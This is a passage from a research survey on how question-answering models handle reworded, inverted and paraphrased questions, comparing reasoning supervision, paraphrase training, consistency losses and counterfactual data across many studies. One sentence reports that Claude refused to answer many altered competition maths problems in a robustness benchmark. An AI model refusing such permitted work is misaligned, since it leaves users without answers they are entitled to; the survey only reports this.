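The researchers compared six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained the models on 1,000 to 100,000 inference examples or on 1,000 to 7,598 common-sense questions, with and without reasons. They averaged each result over five or ten training runs, which makes the results less affected by chance than those of Ho and colleagues, who used single runs.

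They measured robustness in three ways:

- HANS, a separate set of inference examples, catches models that treat shared words as a sign that one sentence supports the other.
- A contrast set of inference examples, edited by people, comes closest of the three to a set of inverted questions.
- "Hard" subsets of the original test data contain examples in which familiar clues point to the wrong answer. In the inference training data, for instance, "sleeping" often goes with a contradiction. These subsets change neither the text nor the question.

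When there was little data, training with reasons generally made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on inference. BART-large, trained on 1,000 examples, gained 1.8 points on the contrast set and 2.0 on a hard subset. When the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer matched their examples, the model lost 2.1 and 2.5 points. So the gain depended on the content of the reasons, not just on having more to learn.

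With more data, training on reasons often lowered performance. Every model except BART-large did worse on some of the hard inference subsets, and the gap between hard and easy examples tended to widen. Both T5 models did worse on HANS at every amount of data. Results on the common-sense questions were mixed, and most gains on the hard subset were about as large as their standard errors.

Ross and colleagues don't list the contrast set among the measures that generally got worse with more data. Their warning about harm is therefore based mainly on clues in unaltered examples, and is less well supported for examples in which an edit has changed the correct answer. Gains on the contrast set and on HANS were only weakly correlated (0.27), so a model can become less dependent on one shortcut without becoming more robust in general.

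The kind of reason also mattered. With 1,000 common-sense questions, reasons why the right option was right raised BART-large's test accuracy by 2.2 points, from 48.3%, while reasons why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. The second kind were longer, but cutting them to the maximum length of the first kind didn't help. They may have been less useful because they mostly discuss things other than the correct answer.

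In each model family, the larger model usually benefited more from reasons. Even the largest had fewer than a billion parameters, so the losses with more data may not occur in current language models.

### Putting the reason first

Other models write the reason before the answer, as Path-FiD did with its evidence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) tested this order on yes/no reasoning problems with misleading correlations planted in the training data. Models trained to reason and then answer did better than those trained on the answers alone. The researchers suggest that a model can easily link a single word, "yes" or "no", to a surface clue, and that intermediate steps make this shortcut harder to use. The advantage shrank when they also broke the planted correlations directly, so the written steps partly made up for flawed data.

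Training a small model on poor reasoning can teach it to link the question directly to the answer. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, studied this problem in models that imitate reasoning written by larger ones. Some of that reasoning doesn't support the answer or adds nothing to it. The researchers' method gives more weight to examples whose reasoning better supports the correct answer.

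### Restating the question

*RoParQ* trains models on a reasoning routine designed for paraphrases. Before answering a multiple-choice question, the model restates it in its own words and uses the new version to check that the same option is still correct. The test has no passages, and each question appears in its original wording and in two paraphrases, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

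To measure stability, the study puts the answer options in eight different orders and calculates the model's accuracy on each of a question's three wordings. The standard deviation of the three accuracies is the spread for that question. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average spread, so a higher score means more stable answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, the score rose from 2.186 to 2.629, so the spread fell from about 0.22 to 0.16. The table converts all the scores to spreads in this way.

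| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | Spread | Mathematics: accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.220 → 0.162 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.158 → 0.138 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.139 → 0.132 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.045 → 0.035 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more stable. In mathematics, only Qwen3-4B improved on both measures. Llama became more stable but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while Mistral became more accurate but less stable.

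Spread has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that gets a question wrong every time has a spread of zero. Mistral's higher spread in mathematics may partly reflect questions it used to get wrong under every wording and now gets right under some. Llama's result is more worrying, because some of its added stability may have come from repeating wrong answers.

Some of Llama's gains probably also come from how the study chose the questions. It kept a question only if the original Llama-3.1-8B was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings, but not for all three. The "before" figures therefore come from questions on which Llama was unstable. Almost any change to the model would disturb that pattern and could make it look more stable. Llama did improve much more than the other two models, whose answers were not used to select the questions.

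The study has no control that separates the effect of training on reasoning from the effect of seeing paraphrases. The fine-tuned models practiced on original and reworded questions from the same collection, and their test instructions differed from those given to the untrained models. On general-knowledge questions, the fine-tuned models restated the question before answering, while the untrained models answered first and explained afterwards. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, the study would need a model trained on the same questions and paraphrases with answers only. Testing the untrained models with the fine-tuned models' instructions would show how much the prompt alone contributes.

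The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shows no clear advantage either. Its spread on general knowledge was 0.096, compared with 0.093 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.099 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In mathematics, its spread of 0.047 was also between theirs. However, Claude and Gemini had written the paraphrases, and their own wording may have been easier for them.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Testing one model on the same reworded questions with reasoning switched on and off isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Claude, because those two models also differ in other ways. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using models that judge a robot's performance. Each model takes video frames and an instruction as input and scores the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the frames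 the same and reworded the instruction, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

The researchers counted a contradiction if the same video got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. GPT-5.1 gave contradictory scores to 15.3% of the videos when synonyms were substituted, and to 30.0% when the wording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 5.1% and 16.4%, respectively.

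Reasoning reduced contradictions for GPT-5.1 but increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. For Qwen, the researchers compared separately released versions with and without reasoning. Reasoning also made GPT-5.1's scores more accurate and Claude's much less accurate, but hardly changed the average error for Gemini and Qwen.

Changes in meaning probably explain little of this. Three language models had to accept each paraphrase, and in a sample of 210 they caught 24 of the 25 that human checkers flagged. However, judging a video is very different from answering a question about a text, because a model may misread the images as well as the instruction.

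Some of the added contradictions could also come from chance. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) asked two models identically worded questions about medical images three times. Reasoning lowered the agreement between the three answers by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. Jeung and colleagues repeated some of their prompts and found that scores varied much less than they did between paraphrases. But they report one figure per model rather than separate figures with reasoning on and off, so we can't tell how much of the increase in contradictions was due to chance.

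The same doubt applies to a small experiment by Lunardi and colleagues. They asked ordinary language models to write out five chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer. Among models that could do this reliably, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. Sampling several chains may have added randomness that was absent from the main experiment, where each model gave its most probable answer.

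In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of ten moral scenarios, with and without reasoning. With so few scenarios, the test could easily miss a moderate effect of rewording. It also measures only whether verdicts stay the same, not whether they are correct.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, come closer to reading comprehension because one of their four tasks is BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. They introduced typing errors into a tenth of the words, replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, but didn't reword anything. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 examples of each task.

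| Task | Reasoning off: clean | With typos | Reasoning on: clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 88% | 77% | 89% | 70% |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 95% | 79% | 91% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 83% | 77% | 86% | 63% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 97% | 93% | 96% | 87% |

With typos, reasoning lowered the average from 81.5% to 75.8%, although it helped on PIQA. On BoolQ alone, the difference is seven questions, which could be due to chance. Over all four tasks, it is about two standard errors. Swapping adjacent letters, a different kind of typo, barely affected BoolQ results (87% without reasoning and 86% with it).

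Zhu and colleagues think that reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. Typos break words into unusual fragments, and the researchers showed that this contributes to errors in smaller models. They couldn't inspect GPT-5.4's internals, so their explanation for its results is less certain. Paraphrases normally use correctly spelled words, so they shouldn't cause this fragmentation. On BoolQ, prompting an older model, GPT-4o, to reason step by step instead reduced the effect of typos, which lowered its score by 8 points when it answered directly and by 3 when it wrote out its reasoning.

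In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. Leading models mostly handled the changes, except that Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Training to reason was evidently not enough to prevent this loss, but the alterations changed the form of the text and had little in common with ordinary rewording.

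None of these comparisons used inverted questions about a passage. The closest evidence is the test by Arcuschin and colleagues, which found a lower contradiction rate with extended reasoning but used questions without a passage.

*Operadic consistency* offers a way to test reasoning models on their own steps. A second model extracts two sub-questions from the reasoning, and the test compares their answers with the answer to the full question. In one example, the reasoning correctly identified Vivien Leigh as a film's female star, and the next sub-question led to the names of her two husbands. But the model answered the full question with "Clark Gable", who was not one of them.

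## Training on the rewritten questions themselves

If a model gives the same answer to "Which film came out first?" and "Which film came out later?", its trainers can add both questions to the training data, each with its correct answer. This usually improves the model's scores on the kinds of rewrite it was trained on, but it is much less certain whether it helps with other kinds.

### Opposite questions from antonyms and negation

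Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, used a program to turn training questions into their opposites. From the most frequent adjectives and verbs in two other datasets, annotators picked those with a clear direction and wrote an antonym for each, producing 64 pairs such as "later" and "earlier". The program replaced any of these words in a question with its antonym. It could also add or remove a "not", for example by turning "which one is owned by Time Inc?" into "which one is not owned by Time Inc?" The correct answer to the new question was the other candidate answer.

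For HotpotQA, this added 3,538 questions to about 90,000. RoBERTa's answers contradicted each other on 65.2% of the comparison questions before training on the added questions, and on 6.3% after. Its F1 on the original comparison questions also rose, from 75.5 to 78.0.

Before this training, RoBERTa gave the same answer, the shrub *Rhodotypos scandens*, when asked which of two plants is native to Asia and when asked which is not. It had probably matched the words "native to" in the passage. Negated questions contributed as much to the improvement on HotpotQA as questions rewritten with antonyms did.

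A model can get both questions in a pair wrong without contradicting itself, so fewer contradictions don't mean that the answers are right. The model contradicted itself on 6.3% of the pairs. If an F1 of 78.0 means that about 78% of the original answers were right, it must have got both questions wrong in about one pair out of six. The test also used the same antonyms and templates as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would do with an antonym it wasn't trained on.

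Asai and Hajishirzi compared this method with ordinary synonym replacement on two smaller tasks. In WIQA, a model must say whether a change to a described process leads to more of something, less of it or no difference. QuaRel has multiple-choice questions about everyday physical relationships, such as whether the sun looks larger from Mercury or from Earth. For WIQA, the program also chained pairs of questions together. For example, if a tsunami makes wood wetter and wetter wood weathers more, then a tsunami causes more weathering.

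| Training | WIQA accuracy | WIQA contradictions | QuaRel accuracy | QuaRel contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 74.9% | 12.0% | 81.1% | 19.2% |
| With synonyms | 75.2% | 12.3% | 83.3% | 14.5% |
| With opposites and chains | 76.3% | 6.0% | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| With opposites, chains and a consistency loss | 77.0% | 5.8% | 85.1% | 10.3% |

On QuaRel, synonyms raised accuracy about two-thirds as much as opposites did and achieved most of the same reduction in contradictions. QuaRel has only about 2,000 training questions, so almost any extra examples may help. The paper describes the gains from synonyms as not notable, which is true of WIQA but not of QuaRel.

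### Penalizing contradictions

The consistency loss in the last row is an extra penalty during training. It compares the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct answer of each question in a pair:

consistency loss = |ln *p*(correct answer to original) − ln *p*(correct answer to opposite)|

Suppose the model gives *The Glass Harbour* a probability of 0.9 for both the "first" question and the "later" question. The correct answer to the "later" question, *Night Ferry*, then has a probability of 0.1, and the loss is |ln 0.9 − ln 0.1| = 2.20. If the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is zero. Training multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

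The loss helped on WIQA and QuaRel but not on HotpotQA, where contradictions rose from 6.3% to 7.2% and F1 fell from 78.0 to 76.9. A possible reason is that training can reduce the loss by making the model less confident in a right answer, since the formula gives a loss of zero even when the model assigns both correct answers a probability of only 0.1.

Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, used a loss without this weakness. It divides the probability of an answer under the right question by the sum of that answer's probabilities under both questions, then takes the negative logarithm of the result. The table compares the two losses for the invented films, assuming the model considers only the two titles. The last column gives the loss for the "first" question.

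| Model | Probability of *The Glass Harbour* for "first" | For "later" | Loss used by Asai and Hajishirzi | Loss used by Dua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Repeats its answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Wrong both times | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.30 |

Dua and colleagues first trained T5 on HotpotQA's comparison questions and then continued the training in several ways.

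| Further training | EM on original questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 51.2% |
| Opposite questions as ordinary examples | 84.9 | 76.7% |
| Also penalizing the other candidate | 87.1 | 85.4% |
| Also comparing the two questions, as in the formula | 88.3 | 87.3% |

Ordinary examples account for most of the gain in consistency, but the extra losses clearly add to it. The failure of the consistency loss on HotpotQA is therefore probably due more to that particular loss than to training on pairs.

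Consistency can also rise just because accuracy improves. The same method raised consistency from 52.1% to 64.7% on ROPES, a dataset that tests whether models can apply a relationship from one passage to a new situation. Johnson and Marasović found that the untrained model's consistency on ROPES was already about as high as its accuracy allowed. Better accuracy alone doesn't explain the HotpotQA result, where adding opposite questions raised EM by 3 points and consistency by more than 25 points.

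A model can get some of the benefit without training on pairs. Dua and colleagues also had a program write the opposite of each test question and required the model to give the two questions different answers, choosing the more probable of the two assignments. This raised the F1 of the original T5 model from 79 to 85.5. The model trained with the contrastive losses scored 85.8 when it answered each question separately. A model may therefore have much of the information it needs to choose correctly but fail to use it when it sees only one question.

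### Practicing the steps of a date comparison

The 2023 study of fact triples recommended sub-questions as an alternative to triples. An earlier experiment had already tried training on sub-questions. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, collected questions such as "Who was born first?" and "Who lived longer?" from HotpotQA and 2Wiki. Their dataset, HieraDate, adds three kinds of question to each original, or main, question. For "Who was born first, George Washington or Lawrence Washington?" they are:

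- Extraction: "What is the birth date of George Washington?"
- Reasoning: "Does February 22, 1732 come before 1718?"
- Inversion: "Who was born later, George Washington or Lawrence Washington?"

For questions about who lived longer, the reasoning questions also ask how old each person was at death. The researchers tested HGN, designed for HotpotQA, and NumNet+, designed for the arithmetic in DROP. HGN can't do the subtractions and NumNet+ can't answer yes or no, so the researchers trained each model only on the types of reasoning question it could answer. They gave both models only the two relevant paragraphs.

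Compared with training on main questions alone, training on everything raised F1 on the main questions from 77.1 to 82.7 for HGN and from 84.6 to 94.9 for NumNet+. In another experiment, adding HieraDate to DROP's training data raised NumNet+'s F1 on the inverted questions from 71.4 to 94.5, with no real change on DROP itself.

The added data included inverted questions built from the same templates as the test, so the jump to 94.5 doesn't show whether the sub-questions helped. The paper nevertheless presents the jump as evidence that HieraDate makes models more robust. A breakdown in its appendix separates the effect of the sub-questions from that of the inverted questions. All scores are F1.

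| Training questions | HGN: main | HGN: inverted | NumNet+: main | NumNet+: inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main only | 77.1 | 75.5 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Main and extraction | 78.4 | 78.2 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Main and reasoning | 79.1 | 76.6 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Main, extraction and reasoning | 80.0 | 78.4 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Main and inverted | 81.0 | 78.0 | 49 to 53 | 45 to 50 |
| All | 82.7 | 78.6 | 94.9 | 94.0 |

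Training on sub-questions helped models answer inverted questions, even when they had not trained on any inverted questions. HGN gained 3.0 points this way, compared with 3.1 from the full mix, and NumNet+ gained 6.0, compared with 11.1. Training on extraction questions alone produced most of these gains, although those questions contain no comparison words.

This is better evidence for reasoning supervision than anything in the study of fact triples. The reason may be that a model answers the sub-questions and the main question with the same component, whereas a separate component produced the triples.

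However, the mixes with sub-questions were also much larger. There are 30,085 main and extraction questions together, compared with 8,745 main questions alone, and no model trained on an equally large set of ordinary questions. The test has only 549 inverted questions, so HGN's 3-point difference could be due to chance. The 6-point difference for NumNet+ is less likely to be, although most of the settings seem to have had only one training run.

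In the breakdown, NumNet+ reached 82.9 on inverted questions after training on main questions alone, so about half of the jump from 71.4 to 94.5 may come from ordinary practice with date comparisons. This is a rough estimate because this model did not train on DROP at the same time.

When trained on only main and inverted questions, NumNet+ did no better than guessing between two names. The researchers repeated the training three times and got similar results. They suspect that two opposite questions about each passage confused the model, but did not investigate further. HGN did not have this problem, and RoBERTa did well when opposite questions were a small part of a large training set.

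Even a model that does each step well can fail to combine them. After training on everything, HGN found 97.3% of the dates for questions that require only a comparison, and it compared every pair of dates correctly. If its errors on the dates were independent, it should have answered about 95% of the main questions correctly, but its EM was 81.2. The model that learned fact triples also often gave a wrong answer when its own triples were right.

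### Why HGN could already answer inverted questions

Before any training on HieraDate, HGN scored 76.2 F1 on the main questions and 81.6 on the inverted ones. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the similar wording of the two sets. Their list of phrases supports this explanation, because the main questions already include both "born first" and "born later". Inverting "Who was born later?" produces "Who was born first?", which could also be a main question, so the model had already been trained on this form of question, though not about the same two people.

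HGN may still have contradicted itself often. Its EM was 66.9 on the main questions and 72.0 on the inverted ones, so it could have answered both correctly in as few as 39% of pairs and repeated the same name in most of the others. The paper reports no scores for pairs, so HGN's good averages don't conflict with RoBERTa's 65.2% contradiction rate.

Training on HieraDate raised HGN's EM on the inverted questions from 72.0 to 76.7 but lowered its F1 from 81.6 to 78.6. Before training, many of HGN's answers probably overlapped with the right name without matching it exactly. Afterwards, its answers were more often either exactly right or completely wrong.

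HGN's training dataset affected its scores on sub-questions much more than on inverted questions. HGN scored 94.6 F1 on the extraction questions after training on HotpotQA, but only 64.6 after training on 2Wiki. On inverted questions, it scored 79.7 and 77.4, respectively. This fits the earlier suggestion that HotpotQA's easy single-step questions prepare a model for sub-questions. It also suggests that sub-questions caused much of the drop in the study of fact triples, which used 2Wiki for training.

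### Training on automatically generated variants

Geva and colleagues ran their question-rewriting pipeline on the training data as well as on the test questions. They capped the number of new examples from each rule at 3, 5 or 10% of the size of the training set, so that the most productive rules wouldn't supply too many of the new examples.

| Model and dataset | F1 on originals | F1 on generated variants | Consistency |
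|---|---|---|---|
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 → 82.7 | 49.9 → 81.9 | 43.1% → 56.4% |
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 → 83.7 | 54.8 → 66.5 | 35.7% → 48.9% |
| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 → 68.8 | 33.7 → 72.4 | 24.3% → 48.2% |

READER's score on the variants rose by 32 points, but its consistency rose by only 13. Much of the rise in score may come from learning when to answer yes or no, since the yes/no variants were enough to explain most of READER's original drop. TASE's 12-point gain on DROP is a better guide to what a model can learn about the other rules, since that test left out yes/no comparisons. All these gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cap that gave the best score on the generated test set.

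UnifiedQA, which had already been trained on many datasets, gained less. Its score on the variants rose from 61.9 to 62.3 for HotpotQA and from 8.1 to 10.5 for DROP, but doubled from 20.4 to 40.8 for IIRC.

The improvements did not carry over to the DROP variants that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand, even though some of the hand-written changes, such as swapping "shortest" and "longest", resemble the program's rules. On these variants, TASE went from 60.4 to 61.1 F1 and UnifiedQA from 30 to 29.6. TASE had learned to handle the program's rewrites without becoming noticeably better at answering rewritten questions in general.

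### Testing on an unpracticed kind of rewrite

To test whether training on rewritten questions makes a model more robust, you can train it on one kind of rewrite and test it on other kinds as well. Its scores should be compared with those of a model trained on the same number of examples without any rewrites. If scores are higher only on the kind it trained on, the model has learned that kind of rewrite. If scores on the other kinds are higher too, and by a larger margin than on the original questions, it has become more robust.

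In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) ran such a test on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions that each come with a passage. They took human edits that change the answer, sorted them by type, and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Every training set had 9,427 examples, and in all but the baseline, 683 of these involved edits. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

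| Training edits | Test: one word replaced | Test: negation | Test: phrase replaced | Test: number or quantity changed | Test: words inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 62.6% | 69.0% | 61.0% | 57.1% |
| One word replaced | 77.4% | 64.3% | 80.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Negation | 63.2% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 61.8% | 65.4% |
| Phrase replaced | 72.3% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 70.0% | 64.9% |

Training on negation raised accuracy on negation by 10 points but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on replaced words and phrases. These losses are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are better evidence that the training didn't help than that it hurt. Training on replaced words carried over to other tests much better and helped on all five, but neither it nor training on replaced phrases helped much with negation.

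Joshi and He explain the failures with an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If every edit in training changes a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to rely only on verbs. It will then miss a change from "two children" to "three children", which a model without this training might have detected. They show in a simplified mathematical model that training on edits that cover only some of the features that determine the answer can be worse than training on no edits. They recommend training on more varied edits.

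*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) found better transfer. It separates changes to what a question is about from changes to what it asks. In the bridge question about *The Glass Harbour*, the first kind might replace that title with *Night Ferry*, and the second might ask when the director died instead of where the director was born. Training on either kind significantly improved results on the other. However, the same automatic method produced both kinds, so the model may also have benefited from learning that method's style.

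The broadest gains came from changing the passages. In *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) took real questions, each with a list of the steps needed to answer it, and used a program to write a new passage for each question so that skipping a step leads to a wrong answer. For a question about how many touchdowns Edward threw in the first quarter, a passage might list four touchdowns by Edward and four in the first quarter, but only two by Edward in the first quarter. It would also include facts about Tom's touchdowns in the second quarter, so that a slightly different question would have a different answer.

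The program produced 525,000 questions covering about 900 patterns of reasoning. Models were trained on these questions first and then on DROP. The table shows their F1 scores with and without the extra training.

| Model | DROP originals | Hand-written variants | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, large | 72.3 → 81.3 | 53.7 → 61.8 | 25.7% → 24.0% |
| T5, large | 76.1 → 81.4 | 53.4 → 60.1 | 29.8% → 26.2% |
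| T5, 3 billion parameters | 82.0 → 86.7 | 61.8 → 66.8 | 24.6% → 23.0% |

The models gained 5 to 8 points on these variants without having trained on them. They gained 6 to 8 points on the variants from *Break, Perturb, Build* that crowd workers had approved, with the yes/no questions removed to keep the comparison fair. TASE gained much less, 0.7 points, from training on the program's rewrites.

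But the models improved about as much on the original questions, so the relative drop shrank only slightly. Training improved their reading comprehension in general, with little sign that it made them especially resistant to rewriting. Variety does seem to matter, as Joshi and He would expect, since giving rare patterns of reasoning more weight added 1.7 to 2.8 points on the two sets of variants. The researchers doubt that the method would help as much on HotpotQA or 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts in simpler ways.

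### Recent training methods

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a current language model on inverted questions about a passage and then tested it on another kind of rewrite. Recent work more often trains on paraphrases, as *RoParQ* did, but these keep the same answer and so give a model no practice in changing it. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) had GPT-4 answer paraphrased questions, 900 of them based on HotpotQA, and trained two smaller Llama models on the results.

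*From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) trained a model on edits that change the answer, but for natural language inference rather than reading comprehension. Training on a small number of examples from a contrast set improved results on that set and lowered accuracy on the original data only from 89.8% to 89.3%. Because the training and test examples came from the same contrast set, the improvement shows only that the model learned those edits.

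Researchers now usually use sub-questions to help a model answer the full question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Locate Then Ask*, built a model that writes and answers a sub-question before giving its final answer. This raised F1 on HotpotQA only from 82.76 to 83.03, and the study did not test rewritten questions. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added sub-questions as hints to both training and test prompts. The hints improved reasoning at first, but as training went on the model came to depend on them and stopped improving. The paper's own method gives hints only for questions hard enough to need them.
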